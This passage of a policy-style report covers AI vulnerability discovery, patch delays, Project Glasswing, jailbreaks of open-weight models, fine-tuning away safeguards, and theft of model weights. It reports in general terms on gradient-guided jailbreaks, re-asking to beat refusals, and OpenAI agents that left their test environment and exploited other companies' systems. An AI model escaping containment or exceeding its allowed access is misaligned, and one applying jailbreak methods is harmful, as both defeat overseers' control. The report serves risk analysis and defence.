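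The owner's choice of update system therefore affects security at least as much as the choice between open and closed source. But automatic updates can break programs. In one study, software projects accepted 65% of the security updates that a tool proposed for their outside components, and 3% of the updates broke the program. An organisation that cannot tolerate a failure will test updates first, and each day of testing is now more dangerous.

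Some equipment rarely gets updates. Industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance periods or guarantees of continuous operation, and only the manufacturer can replace the software in many household devices. Publishing a fix can make things worse for a machine that will never get an update. A manufacturer might repair a flaw in its current door lock but leave the same code in an older model that it no longer supports. An attacker could then compare the new lock's software before and after the repair and find a permanent way into the old one.

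Keeping the flaw quiet would protect the old locks only until somebody found it independently, and it would leave the new ones exposed. The usual advice for equipment that can't receive updates is to isolate it from the rest of the network, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well this works against attacks. Faghani simulated a network in which discovery ran eight times as fast as normal. Weakening the connections between machines by 60% left an overall damage score of 0.83, doubling repair capacity left 0.66, and doing both left 0.62. The simulation's settings were invented, but the results suggest that isolation is a poor substitute for repair where repair is possible.

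### From disclosure to attack

If attackers were already turning fixes into attacks within hours on a large scale, the time between disclosure and attack should have fallen. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE entries. The median delay between entry and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, with no trend. Public exploit code took a median of five days to appear in 2026, compared with one or two days in 2020 to 2025.

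Mandiant, by contrast, found that the average time from a fix to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the fix. AI systems cannot have caused most of that fall, because it happened before they were finding flaws in real software.

The two series disagree partly because they measure different things. Mandiant used an average, which a few attacks that began months before a fix can pull down sharply, while a median hardly moves. The CISA series also leaves out flaws that attackers first used after 90 days. It shows that attackers' usual speed has been steady since 2022 and was already high. Two to five days is too short for most of the updates described above, so even before AI arrived, attackers often used the flaws they chose before defenders had fixed them.

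### What Project Glasswing changed

The best evidence on whether AI helps owners get ahead of attackers comes from an economist's study of Project Glasswing, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). It compared 13 companies and organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with 267 Chinese firms that could not join later because Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models. The study covered October 2025 to September 2026 and measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch. Comparing the two changes cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

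The 13 had each published about 29 flaws a month. After the launch, their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws a month each. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Repairs did not slow down. For flaws that ZDI reported, the results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% compared with other vendors.

The estimated increase depends on the comparison group. It was only about 40%, with weaker statistical support, when measured against 26 large companies outside China that had not joined at the launch. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, so it misses the months when the increase was largest. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they follow different disclosure rules and are mostly smaller. However, Mosk found no sign that the rules or their enforcement had changed, and the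 two groups were moving roughly in parallel before the launch.

Before access, attackers were already using about 1.2% of the 13 firms' flaws when the firms published them. This share fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the 26 others. The number of flaws under attack did not change, so the fall in the share does not mean that attacks fell by 70%. Before launch, the 13 firms published an average of about 380 flaws a month, of which about four were already under attack. If they then publish 850 and four are still under attack, the share falls by about half.

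Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive because the study has only 13 organisations with access, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are. There were also few attacks to count, with only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws and 59 of the Glasswing firms' under attack within three months of publication. Attacks on Chinese products also take much longer to come to light, with the first evidence typically appearing 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing products. The figures can rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 organisations but not a moderate rise or fall.

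The extra flaws were real, and a standard scoring system rated them as dangerous as earlier ones. Fixing them before anyone is known to have used them is a gain, at least for users who installed the fixes. Mosk could not observe who installed them, or which flaws the firms had found but not yet published. Anthropic said that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the measured increase is about 470 disclosures a month across the 13 firms. For flaws that are still secret, repair may already be slower than discovery.

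The programme also changed where outsiders looked for flaws. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, while the number they reported in other companies' software rose about 2.5-fold. An owner with a strong model may therefore lose outside reviewers to smaller projects, even if its code stays open.

### Do owners with private code gain most?

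Lbath and colleagues found that the number of flaws vendors and projects published in their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, after growing by at most 1.3 times a year since 2019. The number published by third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. They concluded that owners had probably gained the most from AI discovery so far. This suggests that an owner with private code and a capable model is in a strong position, because it can scan the full source and fix what it finds, while attackers work from a binary or from the outside.

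The figures only partly support this idea. They count flaws by publisher, and owners often publish flaws that outsiders reported to them. At the Glasswing firms, flaws found internally rose eightfold, from about four to 32 a month per firm, while outside reports tripled. But internal finds made up only about a third of the total increase.

The owners in the count also include open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Firefox is open source too, and its version 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla got this benefit with its source code public. An owner's main advantage may be that the people who find a flaw can also fix it, the step at which bulk reports to strangers fail. Keeping code private also slows attackers'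 search for flaws and stops them from seeing fixes early. Neither study separates these effects by comparing owners of private code with owners of public code.

The steady time to attack has two possible explanations, and Lbath and colleagues say the records are not yet enough to distinguish them. Defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of more serious flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or may be using it in ways the records miss. CISA's catalogue concentrates on threats to American government networks, so it could easily omit attacks on small businesses. In September the firm Gambit Security reported that AI agents were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 a target. No source yet attributes a measurable share of all break-ins to such agents.

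If 2026 has been calm because defenders are keeping up, a few weeks of extra delay from hidden code may be enough to finish a repair. If it has been calm because attackers haven't started, the calm is little evidence of how long a published fix or an old copy of the source will stay harmless. Mosk's results fit both explanations. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but the number of flaws used in attacks stayed flat. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets, a limit that AI could lift.

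Fewer exploited zero-days in the Glasswing firms' products would be the clearest sign that defenders were repairing flaws before attackers used them. Mosk expects any drop to come late, because attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September when the project launched. With only about four a month, even a large drop would be hard to detect within six months.

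## Do released weights expose a model's own weaknesses for good?

A model that finds flaws in software also has weaknesses of its own. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help breaking into a stranger's computer, and many add separate filters that check the request and the reply. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, while others contain strings of characters that look like nonsense to a person.

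A programmer can fix the greeting program's missing length check by adding one line of code, but a jailbreak can't be fixed that way. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can identify the few that let the jailbreak through. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason why fixes for models tend to be imperfect.

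Whether the lessons from code apply depends on who is exploiting the weakness. If a shop uses an open-weight model as its customer-service chatbot and a stranger tricks the chatbot into giving away discounts, the shop is in much the same position as a company that runs a flawed open-source program. The stranger can practise on an identical copy in private, but the shop wants a fix and will install one. If somebody instead downloads the model to write malware and removes its safeguards, the attacker is the person running the model, and nobody who wants a fix can change that copy.

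### What the weights add

People can jailbreak a hosted model by sending it requests and reading the replies. But they learn little from a failed attempt, and the provider can see every attempt.

A model calculates its reply from the input and the weights, so an attacker who has the weights can trace the calculation backwards and work out how changing any part of the input would affect the chance of a forbidden reply, instead of guessing. They can also make as many attempts as they like without being seen, just as someone with their own copy of a binary can crash it repeatedly in private.

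They can change the model too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can easily switch off any filter a developer supplies alongside the weights. They can also remove the model's refusals by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little more on new examples. People have already shared thousands of text models altered this way. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safeguards, so the shop might accidentally damage its chatbot's defences by training it on its own catalogue.

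Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards through those services as well. But the provider can inspect the training examples first and turn a customer away.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Researchers have had trouble measuring how much work removal takes, because they tested defences with different attacks and different measures. *TamperBench* (2026) was an attempt to set a common standard, and tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) adds that a defence may hold throughout a test but fail if the attacker keeps training. Most attackers who can run 100 rounds of training can also run 1,000.

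### Attacks that work on more than one model

An attack developed on one model *transfers* if it also works on another. Transfer is the counterpart of rediscovery, because when a developer withholds a model's weights, attackers may practise on somebody else's open model instead. If attacks nearly always transferred, withholding the weights would do little to protect a model from jailbreaks.

The worry dates from 2023, when researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2, to compute jailbreaks that also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the jailbreaks' success rate was over 45% on GPT-4 and an early Claude, and over 85% on GPT-3.5. Seger and colleagues took the 2023 result as a sign that releasing one model can expose the weaknesses of others.

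Later measurements of attack success vary widely. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the same attack system and reports success rates of 17% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. A second system succeeded less often on both. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports at most 34% on OpenAI's o3-mini and its highest rates on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), 44% to 47% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1, but relatively few worked on GPT-5. All three studies predate the hosted models that companies were selling in late 2026, so their figures don't measure current failure rates.

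As with rediscovery, much of the variation comes from what researchers count. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* sent the hosted models only prompts that had already worked on an open model, which leaves out the attacker's earlier failures. The model the attacker practises on also matters. Prompts that had beaten the more resistant open models transferred better than prompts from models that were easy to fool. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, only 9% of the attacks built for Llama-2 worked on that model, but a larger share worked on GPT-4.

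Similar models tend to share weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models. Jailbreaks always transferred well between models that represented the same text internally in similar ways. Strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models. A company that releases one model and hosts a closely related one may therefore be giving attackers a good model for developing jailbreaks against its own service.

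A low transfer rate offers less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try more than once. If each prompt has an 11% chance of working, the average in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, and the chances are independent, then at least one of 20 prompts will work about 90% of the time. But on average about 18 of the 20 will fail, and the provider can see those failures and close the account. Whether anyone monitors the requests then matters more than whether the weights are secret.

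The GPT-5 result supports the same conclusion. In many of the failed attempts, the model started writing the forbidden reply before a separate filter cut it off. GPT-5 had some of the weaknesses that the attackers had exploited in open models, but OpenAI's control of the system around the model made up for them. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the filter.

### Repairing a copy that somebody else holds

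Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every user. OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people downloaded more than three million times a month from a single site. If somebody had found the same problem in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked the site to remove the old one, but it could not have changed the copies people already had.

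An archived copy of source code becomes less useful to attackers as the owner fixes the running program. A downloaded model is itself the running program, so it will still respond to the same jailbreaks in ten years, and attackers can try each new technique on it.

For the shop, that is a familiar maintenance problem. It can replace the model, or put a filter in front of it that strangers can't remove. But it has to hear about the weakness and act, and organisations have a poor record of installing ordinary software updates. A model also passes through more organisations than most programs do. Other companies may have fine-tuned it, combined it with other tools and passed it on, so the shop may not know which model its chatbot came from.

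### Does the comparison with open-source software fail?

Seger and colleagues argued that the usual argument for open-source software doesn't hold for very capable models. They used a test by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The balance depends on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many people will work on solutions, whether good solutions exist, and how hard it is to get them to users.

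Software does well on this test, according to Seger and colleagues. Attackers would probably find many of the flaws anyway, and programmers can usually write a patch that removes a flaw completely and send it out automatically. With models, attackers can learn much from the weights that they would otherwise struggle to learn, while fixes are slow and partial, and nobody can make users install them. Seger and colleagues called this conclusion tentative. They recommended that developers withhold some future models, at least at first, and offer alternatives such as access for chosen auditors and rewards for reporting problems.

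They overestimated how reliably software gets fixed, since maintainers leave most flaws from bulk reports unfixed and some devices never get updates. So the difference between how fixable code and models are is smaller than it looked in 2023.

Their argument about incentives has held up better. Users have good reason to install a software fix, but a safety update to a model often takes away something they could do before. Seger and colleagues gave the example of someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would rather keep the old version. A criminal running the model can also refuse the update, whereas a criminal who can read a web server's source code can't stop other people from fixing their servers.

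### How much harm does a release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) agreed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can't undo a release or watch what people do with their copies. But they argued that neither fact shows how much harm a release causes. That requires estimating its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, search engines and older tools.

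Their framework has six steps. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk without open models and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of misuse, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, and found six of them incomplete, though they said this didn't make the studies wrong.

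Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable, because these had made it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of real people. They judged the marginal risk low for automated flaw-finding. Attackers already had fuzzers, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had found flaws with open models. They also doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably spot misuse, because attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way.

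The second judgement was reasonable in February 2024, but it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and use them, and that better models would not change the balance dramatically. Open-weight models have since found real flaws and built working attacks, so they now have the ability that was in doubt. There is still little evidence that criminals use open models widely. The doubt about spotting misuse still holds, since Claude Fable refused to help Anil Madhavapeddy, a defender.

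*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the idea of marginal risk but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. It also argues that a comparison on release day can't settle the question, because people may later fine-tune away the protections, and better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to them. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The framework proposes new evaluations after certain changes. These could warn everyone about a released model but couldn't undo its release.

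Marginal risk can also fall with time. An old model keeps its weaknesses, but a criminal gains little from it once stronger models are free to download. Permanent weaknesses therefore matter most while a released model is stronger than anything else people can get.

The two camps have moved closer. Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani both co-wrote Casper and colleagues' review, which takes as given that nobody can recall released weights and that open models are valuable for research. It sets out 16 unsolved technical problems in making open models safer.

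### Protections built in before release

A developer who can't repair a model after release has to protect it beforehand. Most early attempts tried to suppress dangerous knowledge the model had already learned, but attackers could restore it with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning the material at all. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version used keywords alone and removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training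 and did not reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models still had little knowledge of the removed subject after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which an honest user might do, quickly undid the best of the older methods but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

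O'Brien and colleagues describe limits to this protection. A filtered model could still answer questions when given the relevant passage, as it could be through web search. Adding one of the older safeguards helped with that, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the public test set they used, which contains only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make, including its exam questions.

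Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. A model can write good code without knowing much about biological viruses, but it needs to know how programs fail to write safe ones. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and note that an attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss did not work.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI provided some evidence in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new open-weight model as the earlier Kimi K3 with far more late-stage training, in which models practise tasks. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, removed both, and kept the ordinary coding work.

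Moonshot then tested the model on recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the binary and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that ran arbitrary code. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the predecessor had scored 33%.

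The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain from the new training. One likely reason is that Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its own training data contained about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. General coding practice probably also teaches much of the skill. Anyone with enough computing power could take Kimi K3's public weights and add the security exercises that Moonshot left out.

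Refusals also had little effect in Kimi K3. In tests by British and American government institutes, published by NIST, the American standards agency, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Removing the data therefore gave more protection than any safeguard a user would have had to strip out, even though the effect was small.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to release open weights that exceed the most advanced hacking ability already available. This is a marginal-risk argument, so its strength depends on which models are used for comparison. Moonshot says the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But providers still control those models, so a comparison with other open-weight models would have been stricter.

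The company also offered the model as a hosted service for about eleven days before its planned release date for the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can watch how people use a model while it is still possible to change or withdraw it, but eleven days is a short time to observe that use.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Much of what is known about these weaknesses comes from open models. Without the weights, researchers couldn't have compared the internals of 380 pairs of models or measured how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained with and without data filtering so that others could study its effect.

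The permanence of released weights also helps researchers. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. A downloaded copy remains available. They add that weights alone don't support every kind of research. Tracing a bias to its origin, for example, also requires the training data, which many developers of open models don't release.

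Defenders can also use the fact that jailbreaks transfer between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* proposes running a suspicious prompt through small models before it reaches the large one. In one of its examples, a jailbreak written for a model with 70 billion weights also worked on one with 125 million, which takes little enough compute to be used to flag such prompts.

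An owner who wants to keep source code secret can run an open-weight model on their own computers and scan the code without sending any of it to an AI company. Moonshot makes a related argument, that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A hosted model may refuse that work or be withdrawn before the scan is repeated, but anyone with a downloaded copy, including an attacker, can keep using it for as long as it is useful.

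## How long can a developer keep a model's weights, or their equal, from others?

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose exclusive access to the model's capabilities if another company trains an equally good model or somebody steals the weights. Anthropic faced both risks when it kept Mythos Preview from the public to give defenders time, because that time runs out as soon as attackers have an equally capable model.

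### How far open models trail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and frontier models had been six to ten months.

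The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed about the hacking tasks. Its parent agency, NIST, reported that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking but overall only matched GPT-5.2, a model two months older than Opus 4.6. Epoch AI found the reverse in the studies listed on its *Open-weight models* page, where open models trail by about four months in general ability and by six to seven in hacking.

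Lbath and colleagues fitted a line through the best scores on twelve security benchmarks and estimated that open-weight models lag the best AI systems by about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10. They also measured the delay in real use, from when an AI system first found genuine flaws unaided to when an open-weight model first did. It was about ten months for systems whose reports were mostly right, and about fourteen for systems as accurate as an expert. They treat these real-use delays as upper limits, since an open model may have the ability for months before somebody uses it and writes up the result.

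| Source | What it compares | Delay of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | An index of hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Best scores on twelve benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use on real software | 10 to 14 months, as an upper limit |

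Four months and eight months are both short compared with the four years that a typical flaw has lasted. For a developer hoping to keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available, that matters more than the disagreement between the two estimates.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. That jump had looked very large in May, when Anthropic described the results of ExploitBench, a test on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing through 21 of the flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard did so at all, through two flaws and with the help of private tools.

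Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and spent two weeks on safety tests before letting anyone download the weights.

Anthropic's researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 and 56. If the attempts were independent, two equally able models would differ by six or more successes about half the time, so the result doesn't show that either model is better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*,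 wrote for Anthropic that Glasswing had given defenders a head start over attackers with similar models, but that "those models have now arrived".

Lbath and colleagues put the head start at four months. But Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, as Mosk notes, and GLM-5.3's weights became public only around the end of August. Counted from March, the partners' head start was between five and six months.

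GLM-5.3 looks weaker on Epoch AI's index than in Anthropic's comparison. Its score matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The two results may both be right, because Anthropic's comparison covers one kind of target while the index averages over many, and Epoch AI had judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend.

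Z.ai's own figures also suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's spring model, Mythos Preview, but not with its successor, Mythos 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Mosk cites a CAISI figure of 57.2 for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. The testers and settings may have differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

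Closed rivals caught up much sooner. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack in two runs out of ten, compared with three for Mythos Preview. Axios goes too far in concluding that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected, because OpenAI also restricts risky uses of its public models and offers looser versions only to vetted professionals. A rival that guards its model gives most criminals no new abilities, although it does give thieves a second company to steal from.

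### What equal scores leave out

Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen of them and found that they are less informative about the search for unknown flaws, which hiding source code is supposed to slow down. CyberGym, where Z.ai reported a higher score for GLM-5.3 than for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, also uses known flaws. There is separate evidence that open models can search for flaws. In October, according to Lbath and colleagues, 94.5% of the flaws that DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in one production codebase proved genuine, though nobody knows how many it missed.

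The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them. Even so, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only through step 11 of the 32 and then stalled. In different tests at the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) described this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

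In other ways the scores understate the danger. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its set-up for them.

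It is harder to tell what attackers have done with these models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the month or so since its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is some evidence that the alarm was overdone, but victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and a month is not long to plan an attack, carry it out and get caught.

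### Is a few months' lead worth having?

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to repair their systems before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards. Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly a system's owner makes repairs.

In the invented race from earlier, an owner searching at 200 times the old speed finds a given flaw after about nine days on average. Suppose that attackers get the same tool after four months, or 122 days. An owner that needs 45 days for a repair, roughly Chrome's pace, can fix everything it finds in the first 77 days before attackers get the tool, which is nearly every flaw. The vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records took a median of 96 to 119 days. An owner that takes 96 days repairs 94% of the flaws in time. An owner that takes 119 days can repair only those it finds in the first three days, or 28%.

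One more month would raise the slow owner's share from 28% to 97% and barely change the fast owner's. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the repair team can handle every flaw at once and that users install each fix the day it appears. But it shows how people who accept the same four-month figure can reasonably disagree about whether four months helps at all.

The Glasswing firms did use their lead, more than doubling their disclosures with no sign of slower repairs, but they were among the largest software companies in the world. In June, Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which still left out most hospitals, councils and volunteer projects. If attackers turn to those who had no chance to prepare, the lead may redirect some attacks instead of preventing them.

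Open models help people excluded from restricted programmes. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

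Public records of flaws give Delangue some support. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 finders credited with a flaw in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to newcomers. Many of the newcomers presumably used AI tools that anyone can get. But Papadatos's hospital benefits from their work only if it installs the fixes.

Kimmich and John used the short lead to argue against closing source code, because a decision based on what one restricted model can do soon goes out of date. The argument is weaker against withholding weights. NHS England needed its code to stay hidden for as long as the services ran, whereas Anthropic offered defenders only a head start, which can end as planned and still be useful.

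### Stealing the weights

Somebody who had stolen Mythos Preview's weights in April would have had its abilities months before GLM-5.3 came out, and without any safeguards. They would have needed expensive hardware to run it, but a state or a large criminal group could rent or buy that.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard framework for this threat. It lists 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It also sorts attackers into five classes by resources and defines five security levels, each meant to stop a given class of attacker. An attacker in the third class has about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million. One in the fourth has about a hundred people, a year, $10 million and a state's existing tools.

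AI flaw discovery blurs these classes. Spy agencies used to have a supply of zero-days that ordinary criminals lacked, because finding one took scarce experts a long time. Now a model can build an attack on Windows for about $2,000, and Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A third-class attacker may therefore have some of the tools of the fourth. AI helps much less with the rest of a spy agency's work, such as recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment on its way to a data centre.

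The weights must be in the memory of the machines that answer customers' requests, so a thief can attack anything those machines depend on, including the operating system, the drivers for the AI chips and the cloud provider's software. AI developers write little of this software themselves. They have some advantages over most other companies, since they can search for flaws with their strongest unreleased models and install a fix on their own servers without waiting for customers. But they must rely on the vendor to fix a closed-source driver, which may take months.

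The attack may also come from the developer's own AI agents. Lbath and colleagues describe OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' systems. Laboratories including Anthropic and Meta have since reported similar events. Agents like these run on a developer's own network, closer to the weights than an outside hacker would normally get.

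Developers have made commitments about this threat, though outsiders can check little of what they do. According to Lbath and colleagues, the leading laboratories set hacking-ability thresholds that determine which safeguards a model needs before release, and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. When Anthropic activated its third safety level in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. It aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, which leaves the two strongest classes of attacker in RAND's ranking largely unaddressed.

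### A terabyte is hard to carry

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because weights are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second takes about 22 hours. If the owner cuts the connection to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes about three months.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
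|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Source code | 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A written description of one flaw | 10 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.08 seconds |

A limit on outbound data strict enough to stop the theft of source code would also stop most ordinary work, so code is hard to protect once a thief is inside. A secret flaw is even harder to protect. For weights, a limit gives the owner hours or weeks to notice an unusual flow of data. A theft that took three months would also use up most of the lead that made the model worth stealing.

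eWeek reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion weights, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the released model at 320 billion. At one byte per weight, that is 320 to 700 gigabytes, which would take 7 to 16 hours to transfer at the faster speed. A thief can reduce the amount of data by storing each weight less precisely, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat.

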